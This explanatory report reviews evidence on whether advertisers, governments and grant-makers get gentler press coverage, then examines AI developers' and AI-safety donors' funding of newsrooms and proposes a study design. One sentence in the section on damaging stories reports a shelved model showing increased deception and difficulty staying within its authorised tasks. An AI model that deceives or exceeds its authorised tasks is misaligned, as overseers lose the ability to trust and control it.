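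History gives some reason to doubt that advertising income simply corrupts the press. In the nineteenth century, most American newspapers were aligned with a political party, and the parties rewarded them. Brooklyn's laws, for instance, allowed up to $100,000 for four official party newspapers to print new ordinances. Petrova (2011) found in *Newspapers and Parties* that places with higher advertising revenues were more likely to have newspapers independent of the parties, and that new newspapers there were more likely to start out independent.

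In the 2009 draft of *Newspapers and Parties*, Petrova estimated from data on 7,319 newspapers that a rise of one standard deviation in local advertising profitability made a newspaper 2.4 percentage points more likely to be independent in a given year. Rising advertising rates could account for about a third of the growth in independent newspapers between 1881 and 1886.

Newspapers that were already independent might have attracted richer advertisers, rather than richer advertisers making newspapers independent. To deal with this, Petrova used local restrictions on posters and other outdoor advertising in Massachusetts, which pushed advertisers towards newspapers of every kind. Advertising still appeared to promote independence, but the estimates rose sharply, to between 44 and 73 percentage points. They are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

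Petrova measured newspapers' independence from political parties. The study shows that a second source of income can free a newspaper from the first, but a newspaper that no longer needed a party's printing contract might still have protected its advertisers.

In Ellman and Germano's model, readers want accurate news, while advertisers want less coverage of subjects that discourage readers from buying, such as the health effects of smoking. A newspaper with no competitor balances these preferences, and it covers such subjects less as advertising grows. With two newspapers, heavy advertising has the opposite effect, because each reader brings in so much advertising money that both papers report more accurately to attract readers.

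This protection fails if advertisers can credibly threaten to leave any newspaper that reports too much. In Ellman and Germano's worked example, accuracy runs from 0 to 1. When advertising is heavy, a monopoly newspaper chooses 0.375, the lowest level at which all its readers will still take the paper if it is free, while two competing newspapers both choose 1. If advertisers can make threats, the competing newspapers also fall to 0.375, and they do so with less than half as much advertising as the monopoly needs to reach that level.

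There are real examples of such threats. The carmaker Chrysler wrote to a hundred newspapers and magazines requiring advance notice of any content that readers might find provocative. The result also applies to non-advertisers who can withdraw a significant part of a newspaper's income. After the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* criticised the electricity company Endesa, the company began paying for a costly supplement in the paper. Ellman and Germano report observers' claims that this was a hidden subsidy and that Endesa threatened to withdraw it if the criticism continued.

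Competition also limits bias only if readers can tell which newspaper is more accurate. If they can't, the model predicts extreme bias with any amount of advertising. Readers can notice a slanted article more easily than a missing one, so competition may protect them better against slant than against omission.

The size of each funder affects whether a newspaper can profit from a story that offends one of them. Suppose a story would bring in $500,000 in new subscriptions. If it offends a single funder who pays $2 million a year, and that funder withdraws, the newspaper loses money by publishing. If the same $2 million comes equally from ten funders and one withdraws, the newspaper loses $200,000 in funding but still makes money on the story.

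But if the story offends all ten funders, the newspaper is no safer than it would be with one. Ellman and Germano point out that companies in the same industry tend to dislike the same news. A report that puts people off smoking, for example, hurts every tobacco company. A newspaper investigating one AI developer's broken promise would be safer with ten developers funding it than with one, but perhaps no safer if it were investigating whether the whole technology is dangerous. Ten funders from unrelated industries would be safer in both cases.

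### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree about what a paying company gets, and about what would prevent it.

| Theory | Effect on coverage | More competing outlets | Outlets that take no money from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda model | Framing that suits business in general | Little help if their owners, advertisers and sources are alike | Much the same slant |
| Besley and Prat | Silence on a particular adverse event, from every outlet that has the story or from none | Silence becomes less likely | Publish, so paying the others is pointless |
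| Trombetta and Rossignoli | Silence from enough outlets to keep most people uninformed | Past some point, silence can become more likely | Publish, but reach too few people |
| Infrastructural capture | Possibly gentler treatment of the supplier | Little help if all use the same supplier | Affected if they use its services |
| Ellman and Germano | Thin or inaccurate coverage of subjects that advertisers dislike | More accuracy, unless advertisers can threaten to leave | Report accurately and may draw readers away |

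To find stories that outlets left out, a researcher needs a list of adverse events from a source other than the press, such as court filings or product recalls, and can then check which outlets reported each one. A study that only rates the tone of published articles would miss these omissions. It could even find that a captured newspaper was tougher on its funder than other newspapers were, if the captured newspaper covered only scandals too large to ignore.

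Coverage of a funder's competitors helps show whether a newspaper is protecting that funder or softening a subject to please advertisers in general. A newspaper protecting one funder would report its rivals' failures as fully as other newspapers do. If the aim is to please advertisers in general, the newspaper would also go easy on rivals with the same problem, including those that pay it nothing.

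Another way to test these theories is to compare newspapers by the share of revenue they get from the funder. If payment depends on coverage, a newspaper that gets 20% of its income from a company should cover it more gently than one that gets 1%, and the difference should grow as a contract nears renewal. Cognitive capture would change more slowly and could persist after the money stopped. In the propaganda model, the share matters less because ownership, sources and ideology would favour the company anyway.

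A comparison of paid and unpaid newspapers can't detect a bias that both groups share. If every newsroom relies on the same developer for interviews and software, both groups could cover it equally gently, and the comparison would show no effect of money. A lack of cancelled contracts wouldn't prove that money has no influence either. In Ellman and Germano's model, newspapers give in to a credible threat in advance, so the advertiser never has to carry it out.

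## Do advertisers and other funders of the press get gentler coverage?

Most of the careful studies find that magazines and newspapers cover their funders more favourably, although some outlets seem to resist. It is hard to show that the money is the cause, because companies advertise where they expect to find willing customers, and a magazine may praise its advertisers simply because its writers and readers like the same things. Journalists' assurances don't settle the matter. In 1996 *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors at several American personal-finance magazines that advertisers had no influence on what they published, but two economists later found that three of those magazines favoured their advertisers.

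### Influence, or a good match?

*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) covers recommendations made between 1997 and 2002 of mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and invest them. Much of what makes a fund attractive, such as its fees and past returns, is on record, so researchers can tell favouritism from taste more easily than they could with cars or wine.

A fund whose management company had spent more than $1 million on advertising in *Money* over the previous year had a 3.0% chance of appearing on the magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 1.3% for a fund whose company had not advertised there. But good companies might both advertise more and deserve more praise, so Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds of the same type in the same month and allowed for fees, returns, independent ratings, size, recent inflows of money and the company's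 total advertising spending.

| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from fund companies | Typical chance of a recommendation | Increase for each $1 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiplinger's* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 percentage points |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | – | No significant change |
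| *New York Times* | 1.1% | – | No significant change |

The increases look tiny because there are thousands of funds and few recommendations. At *SmartMoney*, $1 million of advertising roughly doubled a fund's chance of being recommended. According to the statistical model, advertising accounted for eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list and more than a fifth of the recommendations in the other two magazines.

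Praise of a company's funds increased with its advertising, but criticism did not. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that advertising made readers curious about the company and the magazines were satisfying that curiosity, because criticism should then have increased too. Another innocent explanation is that one magazine's readers particularly liked certain companies. To test this, Reuter and Zitzewitz predicted each company's advertising in one magazine from its advertising in the other two, and the results hardly changed. The test does not rule out a liking shared by the readers of all three magazines.

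Companies that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it than companies that did not. There was only weak evidence that companies that stopped advertising in *Kiplinger's* lost recommendations. The advertising was not randomly assigned, and Reuter and Zitzewitz accept that they cannot rule out every other explanation, but they consider advertisers' influence the most likely one.

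The influence may have come through personal contact between advertisers and reporters, without any order from the advertising department. A former reporter at one of the magazines said that reporters screened a database for suitable funds, then chose among them partly by whether they had a senior contact to quote. Large advertisers often made a point of meeting reporters when they visited the offices on business.

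### Praise, silence and softer words

A recommendation in one of the magazines was valuable to the fund company, because new investment increased the fund's size by 7% to 8% over the next year. Readers lost little from the favouritism, because the advertisers' funds performed about as well as those they displaced, though readers would generally have done better with the cheapest funds. The magazines did not criticise advertisers' funds significantly less than others, so the study is better evidence that advertising increases praise than that it suppresses adverse findings.

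Research on smoking bears more directly on whether advertising suppresses coverage. *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) examined 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, 11.9% of magazines without cigarette advertisements published an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% of magazines that carried them. That gap could easily have arisen by chance. Among women's magazines the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%, a statistically significant difference.

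The link was clearer when Warner and colleagues looked at the share of a magazine's advertising revenue that came from cigarettes. A magazine with the average share, 6%, was 38% less likely to cover the risks of smoking than one with no cigarette advertising, with a plausible range of 18% to 55%. Each additional percentage point of advertising revenue from cigarettes reduced the likelihood of coverage three times as much in women's magazines as in other magazines.

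The main weakness is that magazines also choose their advertisers. An editor who worries about health may both refuse cigarette advertisements and commission articles about lung cancer. The researchers controlled for other influences on coverage, but the result for women's magazines depends heavily on those controls. After adjustment, the odds of covering the risks of smoking were 0.13 times as high for women's magazines with cigarette advertisements as for those without, compared with about 0.4 times when calculated from the percentages alone.

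Car recalls offer a cleaner test because they provide a list of bad news about manufacturers that newspapers did not compile. Recalls also put readers' interests in conflict with advertisers', since drivers want to hear about dangerous faults and manufacturers would prefer little coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) used data from 2000 to 2014 and found that American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly in their pages over the previous two years.

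A good match between advertiser and readers cannot easily explain this. If a carmaker advertises in a newspaper because many readers drive its cars, those readers have more reason than others to want news of a recall. Regular advertisers may still differ from other companies in ways that affect coverage, such as having press officers who are better at playing down a fault.

Some evidence points the other way. Reuter and Zitzewitz describe a 2004 study by Gregory Miller, which found that the media were no less likely to break the story of an accounting fraud when the company came from one of the 15 industries most inclined to advertise. But Miller had advertising figures only for whole industries, so he would have missed a newspaper that protected its own advertisers while exposing their competitors.

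Newspapers can also soften the stories they do publish. In 2004 May Department Stores, based in St. Louis, agreed to buy a rival chain. Both the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the deal accurately, but the *Post-Dispatch* quoted the delighted chief executive near the top of its report, while the *Journal* pointed out that the price was well above analysts' highest prediction.

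Gurun and Butler (2012) use this example to introduce a larger comparison in *Don't Believe the Hype*. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 330,000 stories from 2002 to 2006 in eight local newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal* and a newswire, and counted words with a negative meaning in finance. On average, about 1.7% of words were negative. When outlets wrote about the same company in the same month, the share of negative words was about half a percentage point lower in those within 100 miles of its headquarters.

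Local pride might explain that, so Gurun and Butler examined advertising separately. Companies that spent more on newspaper advertising received gentler wording, but a company with good news may also choose to advertise more. They therefore predicted each company's advertising from what other companies in its industry spent. With this method, the estimated effect of local advertising was several times larger. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in a company's local advertising meant about one fewer negative word in every 750 words.

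The method assumes that an industry's advertising affects a company's coverage only through the company's own advertising. That would be wrong if industries advertise most when they are thriving, although Gurun and Butler allowed for each company's profits and share price. A more serious weakness is that their data included a company's total spending on local newspapers but not which newspapers received it, so they could not connect a newspaper's tone with the money it received from the company. Counting words also misses irony, context and stories that never ran.

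### When the advertiser is a government

Governments also buy advertising, but it can be hard to tell whether this softens coverage. A left-wing president, for example, may advertise in left-wing newspapers that would have been gentle anyway. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) addressed this by comparing each newspaper's coverage at different times under the same president.

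Di Tella and Franceschelli studied Argentina's four main national newspapers from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the serving government, and the researchers compared this with the government's monthly spending on advertising in each newspaper. Comparing each newspaper only with itself over time removed more than half of the simple correlation between advertising and coverage, which suggests that political sympathy explained much of it. After this adjustment, an extra 260,000 pesos of advertising in a month (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages on corruption. When the researchers also allowed for gradual trends within each presidency, the figure shrank to about 0.14 and was only marginally significant.

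The amount of government advertising in a newspaper was unrelated to how much space it gave to scandals involving trade unions, the church or the police. This is evidence against the idea that newspapers with more government advertising were simply less interested in scandal in general.

The correlation could also arise because a government withdraws advertising to punish a newspaper that keeps reporting on corruption. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* published a series on a bribery scandal involving the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the withdrawal violated the newspaper's right to free speech. At the national newspapers, changes in advertising tended to come before changes in coverage, which fits influence better than punishment. But the government may also have avoided placing advertisements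 beside stories about its own corruption, and Di Tella and Franceschelli claim only a correlation.

The study found no robust link between advertising and which newspaper broke a scandal first, or how many scandals a newspaper had yet to report after another had. Advertising was instead linked to how much space a newspaper gave a scandal over time. Researchers who checked only whether each newspaper had mentioned each scandal might have missed this link.

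*El framing de la economia en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022) examined 22 local newspapers during the 2017 election campaign. Those that carried national government advertisements were more likely to present national economic news positively. The pattern was stronger where the local government belonged to the president's party, so the effects of politics and money are again hard to separate.

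The Hungarian state has used advertising to reshape the media market, and researchers now have better data on the practice, according to *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) found that the government favoured politically connected media with advertising and that those media gave its corruption scandals less coverage. The study concentrated on abrupt shifts when an outlet changed owners. A commercial explanation for these shifts is unlikely, because an outlet's readership, and so its ordinary value to an advertiser, does not change overnight. The comparison is weaker at ruling out ideology, because a new owner can bring new politics as well as new money.

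### Grants to newsrooms

The evidence on grants from foundations, Google or Facebook is much weaker. None of the studies above covers these grants, and the research that does has relied largely on interviews with journalists and managers, who may not notice influence or may not want to admit it.

Grants are also harder to study than advertising. Advertising spending changes from month to month, so researchers can compare a newspaper's coverage of a company when it advertises more and when it advertises less. A grant often lasts for years and pays for a project that the newsroom would not otherwise have started, so there may be no earlier coverage to compare. Funders choose newsrooms whose work they already like, and newsrooms apply to funders whose aims they share, so gentle coverage may not result from the grant. A convincing study would compare how successful and narrowly unsuccessful applicants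 for the same grants covered the funder before and after the decision.

Until someone does this, the advertising results are only a rough guide. A technology company that gives grants resembles an advertiser because it has products to protect. A foundation may have no products, and is more likely to influence which subjects get covered. A newspaper with a grant to report on malaria will publish more about malaria. That may serve the public but still leave fewer reporters for other subjects.

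### Which outlets resist

An outlet's dependence on the funder seems to matter more than whether it takes the funder's money. Across all 99 magazines, Warner and colleagues found that those with a larger share of revenue from cigarette advertising were clearly less likely to cover the risks of smoking. Whether a magazine carried any cigarette advertisements had no clear relation to its coverage, except among women's magazines, where those that did were less likely to cover the risks. The magazines that favoured fund companies in their coverage got 15% to 28% of their advertising revenue from those companies, while the two newspapers that did not favour them got less than 4%.

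The evidence that advertising didn't influence the two newspapers is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the magazines. The *Wall Street Journal* column in the study mostly reported news about funds and rarely recommended any. The *New York Times* column profiled one fund a week, 201 in all, so a modest bias could have gone undetected. Gurun and Butler also concluded that advertising did not soften coverage in national media. But their estimate for national advertising was about as large as their estimate for local advertising, in the opposite direction, and too imprecise to show much.

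A small share of revenue does not guarantee independence either. Government advertising made up less than 5% of the total at *Clarín*, Argentina's biggest-selling daily, but the paper's coverage of corruption still shrank when that advertising grew. Its parent company had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which extended the company's cable-television licences for ten years. *Noticias*, a critical magazine that received no government advertising, also lost half its private advertising after it sued for discrimination, even though its circulation was rising. Di Tella and Franceschelli point out that many private advertisers in Argentina depended on the government's decisions. Counting only what a funder pays directly can therefore understate its influence.

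Refusing advertisements removes one source of bias but doesn't guarantee good recommendations. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising, yet the domestic stock funds it recommended later earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds. Adjusting for risk made the shortfall statistically insignificant.

Competition for readers gives newspapers a reason to resist pressure from advertisers. At *Clarín* and its rival *La Nación*, each extra front page on corruption in a month was associated with about 1.8 million more copies sold. If the correlations of corruption coverage with sales and with government advertising were causal, the government would have had to spend 1.15 million pesos on advertising to remove one front page, and the newspaper would have lost about 2.07 million pesos in sales. Dropping the front page would be profitable only if the newspaper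 saved at least 0.51 pesos on each copy it didn't print. Di Tella and Franceschelli suggest that readers' reaction may explain why newspapers shortened their coverage of scandals but did not delay reporting them.

Competition for advertising seems to make newspapers easier for advertisers to influence. In October 2003 Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, entered Pittsburgh and St. Louis and threatened a large source of income for the cities' newspapers. Afterwards, the more a company spent on local advertising, the gentler its coverage became in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, and the change was larger for companies based nearby. Gurun and Butler had no comparison newspapers in this test, so something else that changed at the two papers after 2003 could be responsible. Still, the result fits the idea that a newspaper becomes easier to influence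 as it loses other income.

Readers also can't count on different outlets' biases to cancel out. Someone who reads both a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper may get a fair picture of politics, but Reuter and Zitzewitz note that few publications have a reason to lean against advertisers. One newspaper may still print what the others leave out, but the others' readers may not see it. In more than half of the 101 corruption scandals in Argentina, only one of the four newspapers put the story on its front page.

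## Has AI developers' money changed how journalists cover them?

AI developers now pay many of the news organisations that cover them. OpenAI has led the way by signing licensing deals, giving grants, supporting local newsletters and buying a talk show. Publishers that take its money still run damaging stories about it, but nobody seems to have measured whether they run fewer than they otherwise would. Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism, and their money could bias coverage in the opposite direction.

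### Payments for articles

The largest known sums come from licensing deals. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, lets OpenAI use its current and archived articles to train models and answer users' questions. The deal could bring News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology, according to unnamed people familiar with the deal cited in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI, WSJ Owner News Corp Strike Content Deal*. Neither company would discuss the deal's length or value, the Associated Press reported in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*.

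By January 2025, OpenAI had deals with about 20 media organisations, covering 160 outlets (Axios, 2025). News Corp has agreed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

Other publishers went to court. By June 2026 OpenAI had faced about a dozen claims, the first from the *New York Times*. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and then settled by signing a commercial agreement. A publisher that is suing OpenAI also has a financial interest in the company's reputation, so its newsroom has a conflict of interest even without a deal.

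OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason to pay publishers. In February 2026, Americans were asking ChatGPT for local news about a million times a week, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). A company that needs fresh articles would pay for them even if it did not care how publishers covered it. But a publisher that wants its contract renewed has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

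### Newsletters and grants

Axios, an American news company, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Under a three-year deal announced in January 2025, OpenAI pays to start local newsletters and gives Axios staff free use of its tools. In return, OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free articles. The deal began with four cities, which Axios chose, and has grown to thirteen newsletters. CJR reports that the money covers staff and technology, but neither company would disclose the amount or say whether the deal stops Axios from suing OpenAI.

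Axios had laid off 10% of its staff a few months before the deal, and its local newsletters do not yet make a profit. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He left readers to decide whether the coverage is biased, saying that "the market will set the relationship", but readers of the thirteen newsletters can't judge a story that Axios decided not to write.

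OpenAI also gives money to organisations that pass it on to newsrooms. It gave the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in 2023. In July 2026 it promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). By then the project had passed money to 31 newsrooms. The Lenfest Institute, which owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, started a similar programme with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. OpenAI alone is paying for the latest round, with $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

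*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) counts $25 million in cash gifts from OpenAI to American newsrooms over the past few years. That total excludes several large single gifts, yet it is many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Anthropic had given nothing. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and sometimes consults for the American Journalism Project and Lenfest.

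The grants mostly pay for AI products rather than reporting on AI. The *San Francisco Standard* received $150,000 from Lenfest for work that included a new app and a searchable archive, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. Because OpenAI's money reaches newsrooms through Lenfest and the American Journalism Project, an editor who annoys OpenAI may not lose a grant directly, but may still worry about the next round, particularly when OpenAI is the only funder.

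Tofel does not object to newsrooms taking the money and trusts editors to remain independent, but warns that newsrooms depend on grants that are trivial to OpenAI. By Tofel's account, OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest. Facebook was also a large funder of news before it withdrew. Tofel thinks any newsroom that takes OpenAI's money should spend a comparable amount on investigating AI companies.

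### A talk show of its own

In April 2026 OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), which streams a three-hour live talk show every weekday. The show has about 70,000 viewers an episode, many of them founders and investors. The price was reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

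The show earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in 2026, but OpenAI planned to close the show's advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. At a price of $200 million, OpenAI would have paid 40 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue. Giving up that revenue makes sense only if OpenAI wanted the audience or the hosts' skills more than the income. It would also leave the show dependent on OpenAI for its funding.

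In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, it welcomed the hosts' talent for communications and marketing, which it wants to use outside the show. OpenAI placed TBPN in its strategy organisation, where it reports to Chris Lehane, the executive who also championed the Axios deal. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) gives Lehane's title as chief global affairs officer. The Decoder incorrectly calls him the head of communications and argues that a programme in that department cannot be independent. The objection still largely holds, because Lehane's work includes improving public opinion of AI.

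Lehane told Semafor that the contract guarantees editorial independence, and that the show will be more effective the more people recognise it as independent. The second claim has some support. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched an upbeat online magazine, *Future*, in 2021, and that it closed in less than 18 months. An owner who wants an audience may therefore allow some criticism, but not necessarily the criticism that would do the most damage.

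TBPN was friendly before OpenAI bought it, so friendly interviews with OpenAI's executives won't reveal much about the effect of the purchase. Its hosts came from start-ups rather than journalism, and celebrated companies' funding rounds by banging a gong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in one host's first company and called TBPN a favourite show, according to KIOS's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). After the purchase, Altman said the hosts would probably not go any easier on OpenAI. To check, someone could compare how the show treats failures at OpenAI with similar ones at Anthropic or Google, before and after April 2026.

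### Money from donors who worry about AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms and cover AI. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom, with salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Verge*.

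Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that in October 2026 Tarbell pledged at least $10 million in grants to newsrooms and other media ventures by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 for a reporting team at the American public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Tarbell's priorities include investigations of frontier developers and lobbying, along with AI's potential benefits and its effects on jobs. Recipients make all editorial decisions.

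Tarbell has received about $26.0 million since 2022, according to Manifund's grant database, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. That is slightly more than the cash American newsrooms have received from OpenAI, by Tofel's count, but only about half of what News Corp's licence brings in each year, if the reported value is right.

| Tarbell's largest recorded funders | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
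| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | Under 1% |

Tarbell's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), began as a foundation to manage the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so a damaging story about OpenAI might benefit Anthropic and therefore him. By the standard that applies to OpenAI's grants, this is a conflict of interest.

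It is harder to say whether this interest would favor alarming or reassuring coverage of AI in general. Alarming stories could lead to regulation that costs every developer money, including Anthropic, but they could also help a company with a reputation for caution. Coefficient Giving's beliefs may matter more than Moskovitz's shares, because a foundation that thinks AI could be very dangerous has a reason to pay for stories about the danger even if it has no investments.

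Tarbell's money also directly funds coverage of AI developers, whereas OpenAI's grants usually pay for software. Tarbell can therefore affect what the public reads without directing any story, by paying for more investigations of frontier developers. This may correct a shortage of such reporting, but donors have still helped choose that shortage over others.

Some of the people reporters interview also help fund them. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several of its journalists had approached Hobbhahn for their stories. In the recommendation, which Manifund reproduces, Hobbhahn praises the fellows for reading papers carefully, making fewer factual errors than other journalists and asking critical questions. This testimony is useful because Hobbhahn knows the subject, but Hobbhahn also has a stake in the programme.

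Several news organisations have links to funders of both kinds, AI companies and their critics, so outlets can't be divided into two separate groups by funder. The *Seattle Times* and the *San Francisco Standard* are partner newsrooms of Tarbell and members of the Lenfest programme. Vox Media has an agreement with OpenAI, and its technology site, *The Verge*, has employed a series of Tarbell fellows.

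### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits regarded these demands for documents as intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. One of the nonprofits in the NBC story was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and had given money to Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure after the complaint. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani on the complaint.

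OpenAI had a point about the disclosure, because readers would reasonably want to know that a group in the story had helped fund the reporter's employer. NBC accepted this by adding the note. The complaint did not show that anything in the story was wrong. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting because the company could not answer the findings. Crosson said that a strict barrier separates Tarbell's funding from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles.

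People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, but none would say so on the record. Coefficient Giving said it has no involvement in coverage. Tani thought fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, Tani's employer, briefly took on a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

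The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader accusation. The grants database largely supports its account of the funding, as does Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. The funding alone does not show that donors shape coverage. Tarbell's published priorities show that it influences which subjects newsrooms can afford to cover, but the NBC case contains no evidence that a donor changed a story, and Tarbell says it does not select fellows for their views.

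NBC's note covered a small part of the possible conflict of interest. According to Tani and the *Examiner*, NBC told readers about the Future of Life Institute, which supplied under 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding. Readers of a critical story about OpenAI might find it more useful to know that 89% came from a foundation whose co-founder had invested in Anthropic.

Axios discloses less than NBC did after the complaint. According to CJR, it mentions its deal with OpenAI in articles about media deals but not in most of its coverage of the company. If NBC owed readers a note about a minor funder of a reporter's fellowship, Axios owes them one about a company that directly funds thirteen of its newsletters. An anonymous Axios employee told CJR that the lack of disclosure had made some reporters uneasy. Vox Media did disclose its partnership with OpenAI in a critical article about the company's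 charitable foundation, even though the article wasn't about media deals.

### Damaging stories from paid outlets

News outlets that receive money from OpenAI still publish unfavourable stories about it. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. The report described increased deception and difficulty keeping the model within its authorised tasks. In October Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the widely quoted $70 billion, which had counted sales through partners in full. Axios has also covered allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides. In cities where OpenAI helped pay for Axios newsletters, Axios's local reporters have written about fights over data centres.

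These stories would be very unlikely if the deals required silence, but about as likely if the deals had only moderately reduced damaging coverage. Suppose an outlet would normally cover 60% of adverse events at OpenAI, and a deal reduces this to 50%. Over 20 events, the outlet would publish about ten damaging stories rather than twelve. If it decided on each event separately, the chance of it ignoring all 20 would be about one in a million. An observer would almost certainly find several damaging stories in either case, and could not tell from them whether two others were missing.

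Money is also least likely to stop large exclusives because, as in Besley and Prat's model, they cost the most to suppress. A routine lawsuit or a minor safety incident is easier to skip, because a busy editor can easily find a reason to cover something else. The advertising studies also found some effects on how much space a story received and how it was worded, which a list of published scoops would not show.

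The critics' evidence has the same weakness, because a gentle article in a paid outlet may reflect the reporter's honest opinion, and a harsh one by a Tarbell fellow may be accurate. VandeHei was enthusiastic about AI and began talking to AI companies about the future of news in late 2023, more than a year before the OpenAI deal. If Axios turned out to cover OpenAI more kindly than other outlets did, its management's enthusiasm for AI might explain both the coverage and the deal.

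### How a study could settle the question

No published study appears to have compared coverage by outlets that have deals with AI developers and outlets that don't. Researchers could make this comparison using Tobitt's running list of which publishers have signed deals and which have sued. They could identify adverse events at each developer from court filings, regulators' decisions and the companies' own safety reports, then record whether each outlet covered each event, how prominently, in what words, and whether it disclosed any deal.

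Measuring every outlet against the same events would keep researchers from mistaking a quiet month at OpenAI for an effect of its money. They would compare each outlet's coverage before and after it signed, then compare the change with that at outlets that had not signed. If signers went from covering 60% of events to 50% while the others went from 60% to 57%, the estimated effect of signing would be a drop of seven percentage points. Researchers could also check whether an outlet's coverage of adverse events fell for developers that do not pay it, which would suggest that it had lost interest in AI or lost reporters.

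Researchers comparing an outlet's coverage before and after a deal should leave out the months of negotiation or analyse them separately, because an outlet hoping for a deal may soften its coverage before it signs. Axios's contract dates from January 2025, but its conversations with AI companies had begun more than a year earlier. Researchers should also separate publishers that are suing a developer from those with no financial relationship to it. Otherwise, publishers with deals might seem soft on developers only because the plaintiffs are hostile.

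Such a study would have to be large. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, a simple comparison of two groups needs this many outlet-event pairs in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

An outlet-event pair is one outlet's decision about one event. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The researchers would need roughly 400 pairs in each group, or 20 outlets each deciding on 20 events.

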